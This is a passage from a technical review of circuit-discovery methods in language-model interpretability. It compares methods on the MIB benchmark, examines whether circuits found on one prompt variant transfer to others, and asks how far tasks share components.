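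A team can also improve its average by leaving out a task-model pair. On the private prompts, the CMD of Nikankin and colleagues' combined method (lower is better) is within 0.01 of that of EAP-IG-inputs on eight of the team's nine pairs. On the ninth, MCQA in Llama-3.1, it is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Submitting that pair provided useful evidence but raised the combined method's average to 0.08, compared with 0.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. Without it, both averages would be about 0.03 or 0.04.

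### The 2026 leader and its critics

By September 2026, a mask-learning method led MIB's leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 for the method, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores must be CPR, since lower is better for CMD.

Matryoshka Attribution learns one score s for each component or edge. At every training step, it draws a random circuit size k and gives each part of the model the mask value

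σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function and c is a constant chosen so that the mask values add up to k. The method then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Most mask-learning methods need a separate run for each circuit size, but this one trains a single ranking for all sizes. It also needs no penalty for keeping edges, because k already fixes the total.

The method does well on CPR partly because it trains directly on the quantity that CPR measures, using the same kind of counterfactual pairs, and gains from every increase beyond the full model's logit difference. An average of 5.6 means that circuits smaller than the full model favour the right answer about seven times as strongly as the full model does. CMD penalises this overshoot, and the node version's average of 0.92 on that metric is worse than random scores usually get.

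Because overshoot can raise CPR and small circuits count little toward it, Arora and colleagues also propose compactness, which measures how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one and gives small circuits more weight. Overshoot can't raise compactness, since each prompt counts only as right or wrong. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution's lead largely disappears, and it either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the unit of analysis. Drawing small values of k more often during training puts it ahead of integrated gradients but lowers its CPR somewhat.

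The node rankings from Matryoshka Attribution and the weaker gradient methods are largely similar for attention heads but differ for MLP blocks. The stronger baselines produce rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's for both, so errors in scoring MLP blocks may account for much of the weaker methods' lower performance.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed JuntaLearner to address a different problem, backup components. While it patches one set of components, it can hold some later components at their original values so backups can't take over. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, ordinary patching gives the backup name movers a much larger effect than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14). With the later components held fixed, the main name movers have the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

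JuntaLearner averaged a CMD of 0.24 on MIB (lower is better) in a single run without tuning. That is somewhat better than the 0.32 of MIB's best node baseline but worse than the 0.068 that EAP-IG-inputs gets with edges.

### Other methods tested in 2026

A method can also use MIB's prompts without producing comparable scores. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) find circuits without patching or gradients. They run two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model, each on its own, and use the difference between the resulting vectors as a direction. A component scores highly if its output changes along this direction when the original prompt replaces the counterfactual one.

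Saurez and colleagues tested four models on IOI, subject-verb agreement and MCQA, leaving out MCQA in GPT-2 Small. Their method did not have a better CMD than EAP-IG-inputs in any of the 11 model-task combinations. Against plain EAP, it won once, tied three times and lost seven times. This is a respectable result for a method that uses only the last token, and they say they wanted to demonstrate a geometric property rather than build the best discovery method.

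Their scores can't be added to MIB's tables. Two of their four models are not in MIB, and their CPR for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2 Small is 0.97, compared with 1.85 in MIB. Most of their CPR scores are almost exactly 1 − CMD, which suggests they used one ranking for both metrics instead of a separate signed ranking for CPR.

The evidence for relevance patching is narrow in another way, since it covers only one model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares it with MIB's baselines by CMD on every task in Llama-3.1, using the best-performing of several variants. The comparison includes the two model-task pairs on which EAP and EAP-IG already have almost perfect scores.

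### Which rankings hold across tasks

Counting wins pair by pair shows which of MIB's rankings depend on a few large differences. The table gives the number of pairs in which the first method is better, tied or worse on the public test prompts.

| Comparison | Pairs | CMD: better, tied, worse | CPR: better, tied, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs and information flow routes | 11 | 11, 0, 0 | 11, 0, 0 |
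| EAP-IG-inputs and node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 11 | 11, 0, 0 | 8, 1, 2 |
| EAP with counterfactual and with mean ablation | 11 | 11, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 2 |
| EAP-IG-inputs and EAP | 11 | 4, 4, 3 | 11, 0, 0 |
| EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations | 11 | 3, 4, 4 | 9, 1, 1 |
| EAP-IG-inputs and exact edge patching | 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| EAP-IG-inputs and uniform gradient sampling | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |

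EAP-IG-inputs beats information flow routes on both metrics for every task and model, so this is the most secure result here. It also beats node methods in CMD for every task and model, though this partly reflects MIB's rule for measuring the size of a node circuit. Matryoshka Attribution leads consistently only in CPR, where Arora and colleagues report that it beats the runner-up in every task-model pair by 46% to 343%.

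EAP-IG-inputs does not consistently outperform EAP or EAP-IG-activations on CMD. If the goal is a circuit that matches the full model, there is little reason to prefer it to EAP on most of these tasks, except to avoid a failure like EAP's on IOI in Qwen-2.5. The case for EAP-IG-inputs is much stronger on CPR, although some of its advantage over EAP would disappear if EAP's edges kept their absolute scores.

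The rankings of exact patching, learned masks, ensembles and path scoring are based on only two tasks in two small models, and the results for exact patching and path scoring conflict sharply.

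## Whether a circuit found on one set of prompts holds on another

A suite usually tests a circuit on new prompts of the same kind as those used to find it. MIB goes slightly further on IOI, where its private test uses unfamiliar names. But a reader who can identify an indirect object can also do so when the sentence mentions three people, or calls them Person X and Person Y. A circuit that explains how a model performs the task should also transfer to such prompts, meaning that it stays faithful on them.

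Early results suggested that circuits might not transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who showed that the hand-found IOI circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs. That work examined a single circuit, but in 2026 researchers tested transfer across many variants of several tasks, and they disagree about what the failures mean.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

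Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a series of names that appeared earlier in the prompt. Most variants differ from a basic version in one of three ways.

| Task | Complexity | Syntax | Domain |
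|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | three people, or an extra sentence about the right person | order of the names, active or passive voice | "Person X" instead of a name |
| Entity binding | two to eight boxes | which of eight boxes the question is about, commas or full stops | coloured boxes instead of lettered ones |
| Addition | two or three numbers | three wordings of the question | symbols or words |
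| Sequence completion | longer patterns to match | – | – |

(In the passive version of IOI, the missing name belongs to the giver rather than the recipient. The rule of choosing the name that occurs only once still works.)

For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They tested the circuits on 200 other prompts, using the same faithfulness formula as MIB. To see whether a circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they calculated

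shortfall = f(circuit from j, tested on j) − f(circuit from i, tested on j)

Both terms use the same test prompts, so a variant that is harder for every circuit doesn't automatically produce a shortfall. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which measures how much a circuit's faithfulness varies between random samples of its test prompts. The median floor was 0.056.

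The comparison covered only pairs of variants that differ in one respect, and only in models that could do the task reasonably well. This left 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
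| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transfer in both directions for fewer than a third of the 136 pairs of prompt sets, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeed. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

One of the largest failures occurs in Qwen2.5 when the question moves from the first of eight boxes to the last. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on eighth-box questions has a faithfulness of 0.93, but the circuit found on first-box questions has only 0.27. (Rai and colleagues' text also gives 0.93 for the first-box circuit on its own prompts, but their full results list 0.80.) The first-box circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh boxes, so most of the drop occurs at the eighth box. The eighth-box circuit transfers to first-box questions without a shortfall.

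The counterfactual prompts keep the same list and change only the letter in the question. Like MIB's counterfactuals, they exclude whatever the model does before the change, so the two circuits can differ only in how the model looks up a box's contents, not in how it reads the list. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where previous research had identified a single circuit.

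### How serious the failures are

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction as their best evidence of different mechanisms. The table gives the shortfall in each direction and the circuits' edge overlap (shared edges divided by all distinct edges).

| Task and model | Variants A and B | Shortfall of A's circuit on B | Shortfall of B's circuit on A | Noise floor | Edge overlap |
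|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | names, letters | 0.270 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | names, letters | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.032 | 0.38 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5 | names, letters | 0.078 | 0.269 | 0.058 | 0.39 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | three people, extra sentence | 0.064 | 0.242 | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| Entity binding, Llama-3.1 | first box, eighth box | 0.390 | 0.181 | 0.122 | 0.45 |
| Entity binding, Qwen2.5 | third box, eighth box | 0.538 | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.46 |
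| Entity binding, Qwen2.5 | fourth box, eighth box | 0.301 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.48 |

Replacing names with letters causes failures in both directions in all three models, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Some of the other results are less secure. The last pair qualifies by only 0.006. In the pair above it, the third-box circuit scores 1.08 on its own prompts and the eighth-box circuit scores 0.96 on the same prompts. This counts as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer than 1.08 to the full model's value of 1. This pair would transfer in one direction under a measure that penalises overshooting, such as CMD.

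Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. It could also mean that the method found a poor circuit for one of the variants. In Qwen2.5, the circuit from lists of three boxes has a faithfulness of only 0.41 on its own prompts. It does slightly better on lists of eight boxes, at 0.44, but the transfer still fails because the eight-box circuit scores 1.06. On the addition task, by contrast, no shortfall exceeds 0.03, but two pairs still count as one-way because the task's noise floors are so low.

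The noise floor also leaves out an important source of variation, the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. It covers the choice of test prompts, but EAP-IG might have returned a different circuit from another 600 prompts of the same variant. To check how this affects the edges, Rai and colleagues compared circuits from two separate halves of one variant's prompts and found an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap is 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way, 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. By this standard, most variants change the circuit's edges little more than a new sample of prompts would.

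### A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms

Even if a circuit is faithful to every prompt in a dataset, the model may not process all of them in the same way. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two different tasks in equal numbers and running EAP-IG on the mixture. In Llama-3.1, addition and entity binding gave these results:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
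|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are useless on each other's task, but the circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit seems to be two circuits side by side rather than a general mechanism that both tasks share.

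Rai and colleagues got similar results with EAP-IG on all ten combinations of tasks and models they tested. Exact edge patching also produced a circuit that worked for both tasks in the one case where it was feasible to run. Plain EAP was less consistent, showing the effect in seven of nine cases. For addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1, its mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging over a mixed dataset can therefore combine mechanisms or lose one of them.

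A circuit with 5% of the edges in a model of this size contains roughly 50,000 edges, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms. With a smaller limit, keeping more edges for one task would mean keeping fewer for the other, and faithfulness on one of the tasks might fall.

The experiment shows that high faithfulness is no evidence against a task containing several mechanisms. It doesn't show that ordinary benchmark tasks do contain several, since Rai and colleagues mixed the tasks deliberately. It also gives a reason to doubt the usual remedy for narrow prompts, which is to add more templates to the dataset. The resulting circuit may transfer better because it contains a separate part for each template.

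Rai and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models add numbers using many separate heuristics instead of one algorithm. This finding affects how to interpret the good results for addition. If every wording of the question contains the same mixture of sums, the circuit for each wording will include the same mixture of heuristics, so it will transfer to the other wordings. To reveal the heuristics, researchers would have to group the prompts by the numbers in them instead of by wording.

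### Sorting the prompts before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and then finding a separate circuit for each group. Any existing discovery method can do the second step. Their version of the first step, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Run EAP-IG on each prompt separately to get a score for every edge.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
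3. Compress these patterns of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the patterns vary most.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers by k-means clustering.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from a single task in all three models, although the method had no access to the task labels. The circuits found from these clusters were mostly faithful only to their own task, while circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked moderately well on all the tasks.

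Within a task, the clustering results depend on how different the variants are. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transfer in neither direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant. The circuits found from these clusters clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and showed a weaker pattern in a fifth. But random grouping also produced a visible division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

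DCD-Cluster used a standard statistical rule to choose the number of clusters for mixtures of different tasks. Within a single task, the same rule typically gave ten clusters when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the correct number, which a researcher wouldn't know in practice.

Even when clusters divide prompts cleanly, the groups may not need different circuits. In Llama-3.1, the clusters perfectly separate sums in symbols, such as "10 + 50 =", from sums in words. The two variants' circuits have an overlap of only 0.35, lower than in six of the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. Yet each circuit transfers to the other variant. On sums in words, the symbol circuit scores 1.00 and the word circuit 0.97. On sums in symbols, the symbol circuit scores 0.93 and the word circuit 0.90. This example supports treating the clusters as hypotheses about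 the model, as Rai and colleagues do.

Benchmarks would also need new rules to score a method like DCD-Cluster, because it returns several circuits per task and has no settled way of deciding which one applies to a new prompt.

### New samples and new templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the effect of drawing new prompts from the effect of changing the template. It starts from observations by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) that EAP-IG can return a considerably different circuit when researchers resample prompts from the same distribution or paraphrase them.

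Wu and colleagues attribute some of the first problem to EAP-IG's formula, the total change times the average gradient, which gives every step equal weight even if the activation barely moved in some steps and moved a long way in others. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

score = g₁ · Δa₁ + g₂ · Δa₂ + … + gₘ · Δaₘ

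An example from their proof shows how the two methods can rank components differently. Over three steps, component 1 moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67. Component 2 moves by 1 in each step with a gradient of 1/3, so its effect is 1. CEAP gives exactly these values. EAP-IG also gives component 2 a score of 1, but gives component 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11, which puts it first. (The EAP-IG values printed in the paper are three times as large for both components, which doesn't change their order.)

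Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task and measuring how much the resulting circuits overlapped. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Greater stability is useful but doesn't by itself show that a circuit is better, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary edges would be perfectly stable.

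Changing the prompt template had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared all the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also differed between templates, in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

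The counterfactuals may explain part of this division. In some agreement templates, such as "The senator from the ministers", the original and counterfactual prompts differ in the first noun, so attention heads have to carry the information about singular or plural to the end of the prompt. In others, such as "The teachers that the parent", the prompts differ in the last word, where the model makes its prediction, so the information is already there. Circuits found on these two kinds of template could differ even if the model handled all agreement in the same way, because the counterfactuals reveal different stages of the computation. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

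They also give an example of a circuit that fails on another template. On one sentence, the full model gives the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. The circuit found on that sentence gives a difference of 0.072, and a circuit found on a different sentence gives −0.224. They conclude that the transferred circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. But the counterfactual prompt favours the other verb form, so a circuit that passed on no information would probably get a negative value too. Without the value for the fully ablated model, the example shows that the transferred circuit failed, but not that it pushed the model in the wrong direction.

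Franco and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about IOI with a method that traces signals in a single forward pass without patching. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2, circuits for individual prompts form families that correspond to templates. They propose studying circuits for templates instead of whole tasks. Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can express the task in an unlimited number of templates.

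The study also tested whether circuits vary less between prompt templates in sparse models, using transformers that Gao and colleagues (2025) had trained so that most weights are zero. Circuits in these models are smaller, and if the models had room for only one mechanism per task, their circuits should be similar across templates. On a task of closing quotation marks in Python code, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But overlap between different tasks also rose, so the sparsest models may reuse the same components across tasks. Two ordinary models had slightly higher overlap between templates, about 0.37.

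### Different edges with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents the main case against inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. Its experiments kept the task and template fixed and varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. In the task, which tests copying, the model has to output D after a sequence of the form A B C D … A B C. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a control set that mixed all four. They ran each search on three different samples, which produced 75 circuits in total.

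| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit share just over a third of their edges, but two circuits from the same frequency band share hardly more. Most of the difference comes from repeating the search, so low overlap between one circuit from each band is not good evidence that the model has two mechanisms. The differences that come from repeating the search have almost no effect on performance. A circuit from one sample did as well on another sample from its band as on its own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.99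 and 1.02.

The next experiment tested what the edges found in only one condition contribute. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges specific to one frequency band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The band-specific edges therefore help the model copy words of any frequency.

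Redundancy could explain this result. If several routes through the model can do the same job, ACDC removes some and keeps others, as it did with the two interchangeable heads in the toy model. Small differences between prompts may determine which routes it keeps. Edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions restore almost all of the missing accuracy in the four larger models, which suggests that the circuits share a common core and differ in which alternative routes they include.

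The researchers also tested the models without relying on the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. If the model represented the answer differently for rare and common words, its later layers should be less able to use the inserted answer. In the four larger models, the output matched the inserted answer at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of prompts from the same frequency band and pairs from different bands.

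A negative result is more convincing if the tests can detect a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy from the prompt, and another required it to use a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the trained models, and the circuit tests detected this difference in both structure and function. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, much as in the copying task, the circuits for different frequency bands looked different but transferred broadly between bands.

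Transfer is less uniform than the averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands score 92% on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands score only 72% on lower-frequency words. The researchers attribute this to size, because the lower-frequency circuits have more edges and include most of the edges in the higher-frequency circuits. One-way transfer can therefore arise without separate mechanisms. But size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits all had the same share of edges.

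Accuracy may also miss differences that would show up in faithfulness. If a circuit loses a third of the model's logit difference but still ranks the right word first, its accuracy doesn't change, while Rai and colleagues would record a large shortfall in faithfulness.

Both studies also ignore where in the prompt the model uses an edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, which is the usual practice, and cites Haklay and colleagues (2025) for it. If a model used the same edge at the second word of one template and the eighth word of another, the two circuits would look identical. Edge overlap can therefore understate differences between circuits as well as exaggerate them.

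### Different mechanisms or interchangeable parts

The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments varied different things. A model may copy rare and common words the same way but look up the first and last items in a list differently. The disagreement is over what researchers should conclude from two different circuits without further tests.

| Test | If the mechanisms differ | If the parts are interchangeable |
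|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on new prompts of the same kind | circuits differ less than they do between variants | circuits differ about as much as they do between variants |
| Run each circuit on the other variant | each does clearly worse than the variant's own circuit | both work about as well |
| Add edges found on only one variant to a shared core | they help mainly on that variant | they help on both |
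| Move activations from one variant into the other | the output often fails to follow them | the output follows them |

Judging by the first two tests, the circuits for names and letters in GPT-2 Small probably do differ. Their overlap is 0.30, well below the 0.58 for two halves of the same variant, and neither circuit transfers to the other variant. Transfer also fails with exact edge patching, so the failure is not peculiar to EAP-IG. With that method, the name circuit scores 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scores 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the name circuit.

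The evidence from Llama-3.1 is weaker. With circuits from EAP, the change from names to letters and the move from the first box to the eighth each fail in only one direction. This shows that the outcome depends partly on the discovery method, but it doesn't refute the EAP-IG results, because EAP's circuits are less faithful.

Rai and colleagues didn't run the last two tests in the table on any of their seven pairs. Moving activations between variants would be especially informative for the pair that compares names with letters. If a signal that marks the repeated person in a sentence about Mary and John also worked in one about Person X and Person Y, the model would be following the same procedure with different components. If it didn't, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

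Whether a circuit holds across prompt sets may also depend on how much detail the description of its mechanism includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a finding by Franco and colleagues that the same name mover head can receive entirely different internal signals on different IOI templates while still copying the right name. There is one mechanism if it is described as "find the repeated name and copy the other one", but there are several if the description includes the signals that determine where the head attends. Researchers who want to edit or monitor those signals need the more detailed description.

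As with the hand-found IOI circuit, the result also depends on whether researchers test whole components or only the selected edges. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping every outgoing edge of the components in the common core raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Testing whole components can therefore make a circuit appear to transfer when its specific connections don't.

### What transfer failures mean for ranking methods

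A transfer failure is a direct problem for anyone who presents a circuit as the explanation of a task. It matters less for comparing discovery methods, provided that the better method on one prompt variant is also better on others. The results from Rai and colleagues partly test this condition. In the table, each method found its circuit on ordinary two-name IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, and the same circuit was then tested on four other kinds of prompt.

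| Test prompts | Exact edge patching | EAP-IG | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, as in discovery | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Extra sentence | 0.95 | 0.61 | −0.41 |
| Passive voice | 0.83 | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| Three people | 0.77 | 0.42 | −0.62 |
| Letters instead of names | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

All the circuits except exact patching's on the extra-sentence prompts change noticeably, but the order of the methods is the same in every row. EAP-IG also stays ahead of EAP on all of these variants in Llama-3.1. The size of the lead is less stable. Exact patching is ahead of EAP-IG by 0.21 on the original prompts and by only 0.06 on letters. (EAP does much worse here than in MIB, where its CMD on this task and model equals that of EAP-IG-inputs, so the experiments must differ in more than their prompts.)

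In Llama-3.1, which method finds the more faithful circuit for sequence completion depends on the version of the task. On the basic version, EAP's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.79 and EAP-IG's has 0.70. On the two versions with longer patterns, the same EAP circuit scores 0.77 and 0.80, while the same EAP-IG circuit scores 0.84 and 0.89. A benchmark with only the basic version would have ranked EAP above EAP-IG.

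A suite could report such reversals by scoring each circuit on several variants that were not used to find it. It would also need to repeat the search on the original prompts, to show how much of a method's drop in score comes from the new variant and how much from unstable edge selection. In the copying experiments, keeping only the edges that most searches selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so combining several searches might improve some methods.

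## How many different mechanisms the tasks cover

Adding a task to a suite makes the suite's ranking of methods more reliable only if the new task tests something the others don't. If a model uses the same heads for two tasks, a method that handles those heads well will do well on both, and the second result adds little information. Researchers can check for this overlap by comparing the tasks' circuits, but the result depends heavily on how they compare them.

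### Two tasks with one procedure

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A typical Colored Objects prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it, though the tasks look unrelated.

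Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 were the same for IOI and Colored Objects, including most of the heads that copy the answer to the output. The tasks differed mainly in how the model guides these copying heads. In IOI, some earlier heads signal which name to ignore, while in Colored Objects, other heads signal which object the question is about.

GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and the heads that signal what to ignore in IOI were spreading their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The researchers had to specify the wrong colours, so the model didn't solve the task by itself. But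 the experiment is better evidence that the two tasks share a procedure than a count of shared heads is.

A suite that already contains IOI would therefore gain less from Colored Objects than the tasks' different wording suggests. Other tasks, such as Greater-Than, would add more. Merullo and colleagues note that the published Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads or steps with the IOI circuit.

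### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks may also share a component because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including the one on Colored Objects, did not rule this out. They propose testing whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning that it matters more for its own task than for other tasks.

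Four of their six tasks come from MIB: IOI, the colour questions (MCQA), ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The other two are addition and Boolean logic, in which the model evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The five models have up to 4 billion parameters, and a task's circuit here contains every component that appears in the circuits for at least half of its prompts. The two measures are

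consistency = average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

The table gives the median consistency and the average specificity gap in percentage points. Neurons here are the individual units inside MLP blocks.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
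|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

When the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuit EAP-IG finds for a task is consistent, but removing it hurts performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit does. The difference is larger for RelP, but only because of the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

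This result is partly due to the size of the units. Gemma-2 has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A prompt's circuit can include up to 24 components, and EAP-IG fills nearly all of these places with MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 have at least 22 in common, so the circuits could hardly differ. Removing that many blocks presumably also leaves the model unable to do any of the tasks, which would make the gap close to zero whatever mechanisms the tasks use.

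The average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks needs careful interpretation because overlap varies by model family. It is roughly 0.75 in the Gemma models and 0.4 in the Llama and Qwen models, based on the component counts that Li and Subramani list. The circuits still lack specificity in all the models, since the gap for EAP-IG is below 3 points in each.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. These shared components seem more general-purpose than task-specific.

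Addition is the clearest exception. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's, using stricter circuits whose components appear on every prompt. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25%. For the other tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on their own task, or more.

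Circuits of single neurons are much more specific, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. On IOI, removing the recurring neurons doesn't reduce accuracy. A further experiment on Gemma-2 suggests why, using sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

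### Removing a circuit or keeping only the circuit

A difference in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiment in which Rai and colleagues ran circuits for addition and entity binding on each other's task and found both nearly useless. One study removed a circuit from the model, while the other kept only the circuit, and these tests can produce different results for the same two circuits.

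Suppose a model has a general part G that every task needs, a part A for addition and a part B for entity binding. The addition circuit is G and A, and the entity-binding circuit is G and B. Removing the addition circuit takes out G, so the model fails at both tasks and the circuit looks unspecific. Keeping only the addition circuit leaves out B, so the model can add but can't do entity binding, and the circuit looks specific. Removing a circuit therefore shows what the tasks share, while keeping only that circuit shows what each task needs beyond the shared part.

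The studies also used different units. Rai and colleagues selected edges, whereas Li and Subramani removed whole components. Suppose addition uses the edge from head 1 to an MLP block, and entity binding uses the edge from head 2 to the same block. The two edge circuits share no edges, but the two component circuits share the block. Removing the block cuts both routes and stops everything else the block does.

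A smaller difference is how the studies measured importance. Rai and colleagues used the logit difference, while Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the right answer, which also depends on how well the model rules out every other word. Log-probability gives more credit to components that many tasks need.

Other research on edges also suggests that tasks differ substantially. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested formal competence, such as grammar, and five tested functional competence, such as reasoning and knowledge of facts. The circuits overlapped little, even between two formal tasks. But circuits did better on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type.

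Two tasks with low edge overlap can look more independent than they are, because different edges may perform similar functions. High component overlap can have the opposite effect, because the same component may perform different functions in each task. For a suite, it is more informative to keep only one task's circuit and test it on the other task, since suites also score circuits by testing them in isolation.

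### Colour questions and science questions

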